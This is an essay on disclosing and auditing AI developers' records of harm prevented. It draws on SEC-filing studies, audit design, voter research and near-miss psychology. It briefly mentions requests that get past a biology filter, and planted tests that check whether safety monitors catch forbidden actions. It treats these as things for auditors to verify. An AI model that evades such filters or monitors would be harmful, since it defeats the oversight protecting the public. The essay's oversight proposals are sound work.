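An outside examiner needs access to a developer's files to check its red-team times and planted tests, and the public learns the results only if someone publishes them. Where no rule requires publication, companies decide what to disclose. American companies already make that choice about AI incidents when they report to investors, and researchers have compared those reports with what went wrong.

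### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and can face penalties for misleading statements. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) took 1,389 incidents from a public database built on media reports and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. It then searched the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident.

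| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident | 4 |
| A resulting lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without a clear description of the incident | 3 |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only seven incidents (2.3%) reached investors in a form they could have recognised. Most of the 278 general warnings were loosely related at best, since only 84 named both the technology and the kind of harm involved. To check whether their keyword search had missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing new.

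Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had a financial cost or led to formal legal trouble. Zillow, a property website, reported a financial effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million from Cruise, its driverless-car business. Companies disclosed two of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated severe, too few to show whether severity affected disclosure.

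This doesn't mean the companies broke the law. They must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can badly hurt someone yet cost a very large company too little to matter to its shareholders.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study with an easier test. It checked whether the companies involved in 1,901 incidents had ever warned investors about that type of risk, either before the incident or in their next report. In half of the incidents, the company had not. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of incidents where a system failed or somebody attacked it, but in only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, such as by damaging the news media. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and its parent company's filings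 mentioned no risk of that type. AI models did most of the classification, but a human coder who checked 100 incidents agreed closely with them.

On whether companies report the incident itself, the two studies agree. Allmendinger and colleagues put the share that companies reported at under 2%.

General warnings about AI have meanwhile become routine. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research suggesting that such warnings may become less useful to investors. Companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, but this link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to issue warnings whether or not they were exposed.

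Companies would disclose near misses even less often under these rules, because an event that harmed nobody rarely matters to shareholders. The rules also don't cover most of the leading AI developers. Chincholikar and Chawla had to leave out 243 incidents at private companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period they studied. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a dedicated item for AI incidents to the form companies already use to report major events, adding a standing AI section to annual reports, and reversing the 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting. These proposals would cover more companies, but disclosure would still depend on what matters to investors.

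### Who writes the report and who checks it

The developer has to write most of a record of prevented harm, because it holds the logs. It also benefits if readers believe the record, because a large figure for harm averted can attract customers and supports the argument that the developer needs no further regulation.

A developer can mislead readers by publishing only its favorable results, even if every number is accurate. Suppose it has ten safeguards that do nothing, and tests each with a method that makes a useless safeguard look effective 5% of the time. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will believe that a useless safeguard works. An auditor can prevent this by getting a list of all the planned tests before testing starts and checking afterwards that the report accounts for each one.

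Publishing failures may also do more good than publishing successes. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two cases in which disclosing failures seems to have changed behaviour. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public.

Any auditor will have its own interests. A firm the developer hires will want the next contract. A regulator can demand records but may not want to find problems it should have caught, as happened at the FAA before the Washington collision. Research groups depend on the developer for access and may have to accept its limits, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The simplest remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor and decide what it may examine, and for the developer to pay into a common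 fund for audits. The auditor should also be free to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. For example, quoting a request that got past a biology filter would help others get past it. But the public can judge the filter without seeing the wording of the request, as long as an auditor has read it. The oversight board that examined the NSA's phone records worked this way.

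A half-yearly report could divide the material as follows.

| Entry | What the public sees | What only the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events | Number, type and severity | Victims' identities and the logs |
| Near misses | Number at each grade, and what stopped them | How the agent or user got as far as they did |
| Interceptions | Number of people and of attempts, and any change in the rules | A random sample of the blocked requests |
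| False positives | Share of a random sample of blocks that were mistakes | The sampled conversations, with names removed |
| Planted tests | Number sent and number missed | The wording of the tests |
| Harm averted | The range, the baseline and the main assumptions | Confidential inputs to the calculation |

The auditor should choose the sample. Suppose a developer graded 10,000 interceptions and got 1% of the grades wrong. An auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but may find none if the developer picks the 300.

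The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. At the end of each month the developer can publish a hash of the whole log, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the contents. If the auditor computes the hash again a year later, even one altered entry will produce a different result.

A hash can't reveal an event that nobody logged. To test for missing events, the auditor can carry out some harmless forbidden actions without warning the staff who keep the log, then check whether they were recorded. If three out of ten are missing, the log probably lacks many real events too.

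### False positives and timing

To judge a safeguard, readers need to see its false positives as well as its successes. The invented chatbot filter from earlier blocked 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. A report with only one of these numbers would make the filter look better or worse than it is. The EPA published what the Clean Air Act cost alongside what it achieved, so critics could argue about whether the benefits were worth the cost.

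A fixed publication date matters because a company that can choose when to report may wait for a quiet period. Serious incidents need to be reported sooner, but frequent totals are hard to interpret when the numbers are small. If a developer averages four serious near misses a quarter, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one quarter out of twenty, and one or none in about one out of eleven. A reader who compares two quarters could easily mistake this variation for a trend, so comparing periods of a year or more is safer.

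Even a legal deadline may not ensure that a record is published on time, since the EPA has missed most of the deadlines the Clean Air Act sets for its studies.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians and companies have more reason to publish records of the harm they prevented if the public gives them credit for it. The best-known evidence suggests that the public doesn't. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county, after removing swings that affected every county in the same year.

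Voters rewarded disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimated from total federal relief spending that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year term and about $15 in total. This estimate of harm averted is imprecise, with a margin of error that implies a range of about $3 to $27 for the total. Even the low end is a good return, yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

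Voters may have been rewarding payments to themselves. Only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, earned votes. Relief that benefited whole communities, such as clearing debris, earned none, although its results were visible. This explanation fits the data better than another the researchers considered, that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. Almost none of the preparedness money went to individuals, so the study offers little evidence on whether voters would have rewarded preparedness payments to themselves.

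In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

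Survey respondents may want to sound responsible, and Gilens and colleagues tried to check for this. Before mentioning prevention, they asked what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% of people raised prevention while 33% raised relief. They also found that voters passed nine of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of referendums generally. The general rate would predict about eight passing, so this shows that such measures are about as popular as others, but not that they are more popular.

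Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, but many voters in the county data had probably never heard of the local flood project. The imaginary governors also sent no cheques, whereas cheques seemed to earn votes in real elections. Gilens and colleagues suggest that a lack of publicity may explain why prevention goes unrewarded. If they are right, publishing the record could help.

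Politicians may also be misjudging their voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. In their survey, people who learned what their state spent thought it should spend about six times as much on both. That shows support for prevention, but also that people asked about disasters will favour more spending of either kind.

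Neither study gave voters an estimate of the harm a programme had averted and then observed how they voted. Before an election, a state could run that experiment by mailing a random half of its precincts a one-page account of what its flood defences had prevented.

### How people read a near miss

Publishing a near miss may not have the effect the publisher wants. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, two groups saw the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. This design isolates the effect of the paragraph. Their theory predicts that it will make people feel safer.

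Dillon thinks people change how they picture the consequences, while their estimate of the probability stays about the same. If so, a report that corrects that estimate may not make anyone more careful. Dillon recommends adding information about the harm that could have occurred, especially for people who came through earlier near misses unhurt.

The same report from an AI company could worry one reader and reassure another, because people differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of danger or of safety. Scores on the scale helped predict how people responded to an imagined disaster that nearly happened.

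"Our filter stopped the attack" is good publicity for a developer, but it invites people to conclude that the danger is under control and no further safeguards are needed. That conclusion is sometimes right, for example when a tested safeguard held and another was in place as a backup. It is wrong when luck prevented the harm, and the developer has little incentive to disclose that, which is another reason for the auditor to check the grades.

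Officials are probably a better audience than the general public for near-miss reports. AIHA describes safety professionals as almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings. Regulators can employ such people and can require a company to act on what it reports.

### Estimates in political disputes

Large published estimates have often failed to protect the programmes they describe. Dave Stern, who ran CISA's ransomware warnings, lost his job within months of crediting them with $9 billion in savings. That figure may have been easy to ignore because nobody outside CISA could check it, but better-documented estimates have also failed to protect programmes.

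In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles, despite its own studies of the Clean Air Act. If earlier announcements had quoted the full range of estimates instead of the best case, opponents would have had less to attack, though a government that wanted weaker rules might have made the same decision.

Vaccines have the strongest evidence, but their funding is still in dispute. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, appeals to donors partly with estimates of the deaths their money will prevent. At a Gavi pledging event in June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the United States would stop funding the alliance and accused it of neglecting vaccine safety. Other governments had seen much the same figures and pledged money at the event. An estimate of deaths averted doesn't address Kennedy's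 objection unless it also covers deaths caused. Ioannidis and colleagues counted both for COVID-19 vaccines, and other estimates could include both too.

It is even harder to tell whether lives-saved figures persuade parents. The share of American children starting school with both doses of measles vaccine fell while researchers were publishing several of the largest estimates of lives saved. But the share might have fallen further without those estimates, and few parents may have seen them. Health departments could find out by including the figures in reminder letters to a random half of families and comparing how many children in each half get vaccinated.

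Current evidence suggests that publishing the record won't win a developer or agency much public gratitude. The record is more likely to be useful to people whose job is to read it. A budget official can compare the estimated range of harm averted, and the baseline behind it, with the cost of the programme. A legislator who underestimates how much voters care about prevention can show them the record. If a company's staff know that an auditor will publish how many planted tests their monitors missed, they have a reason to fix the monitors beforehand.
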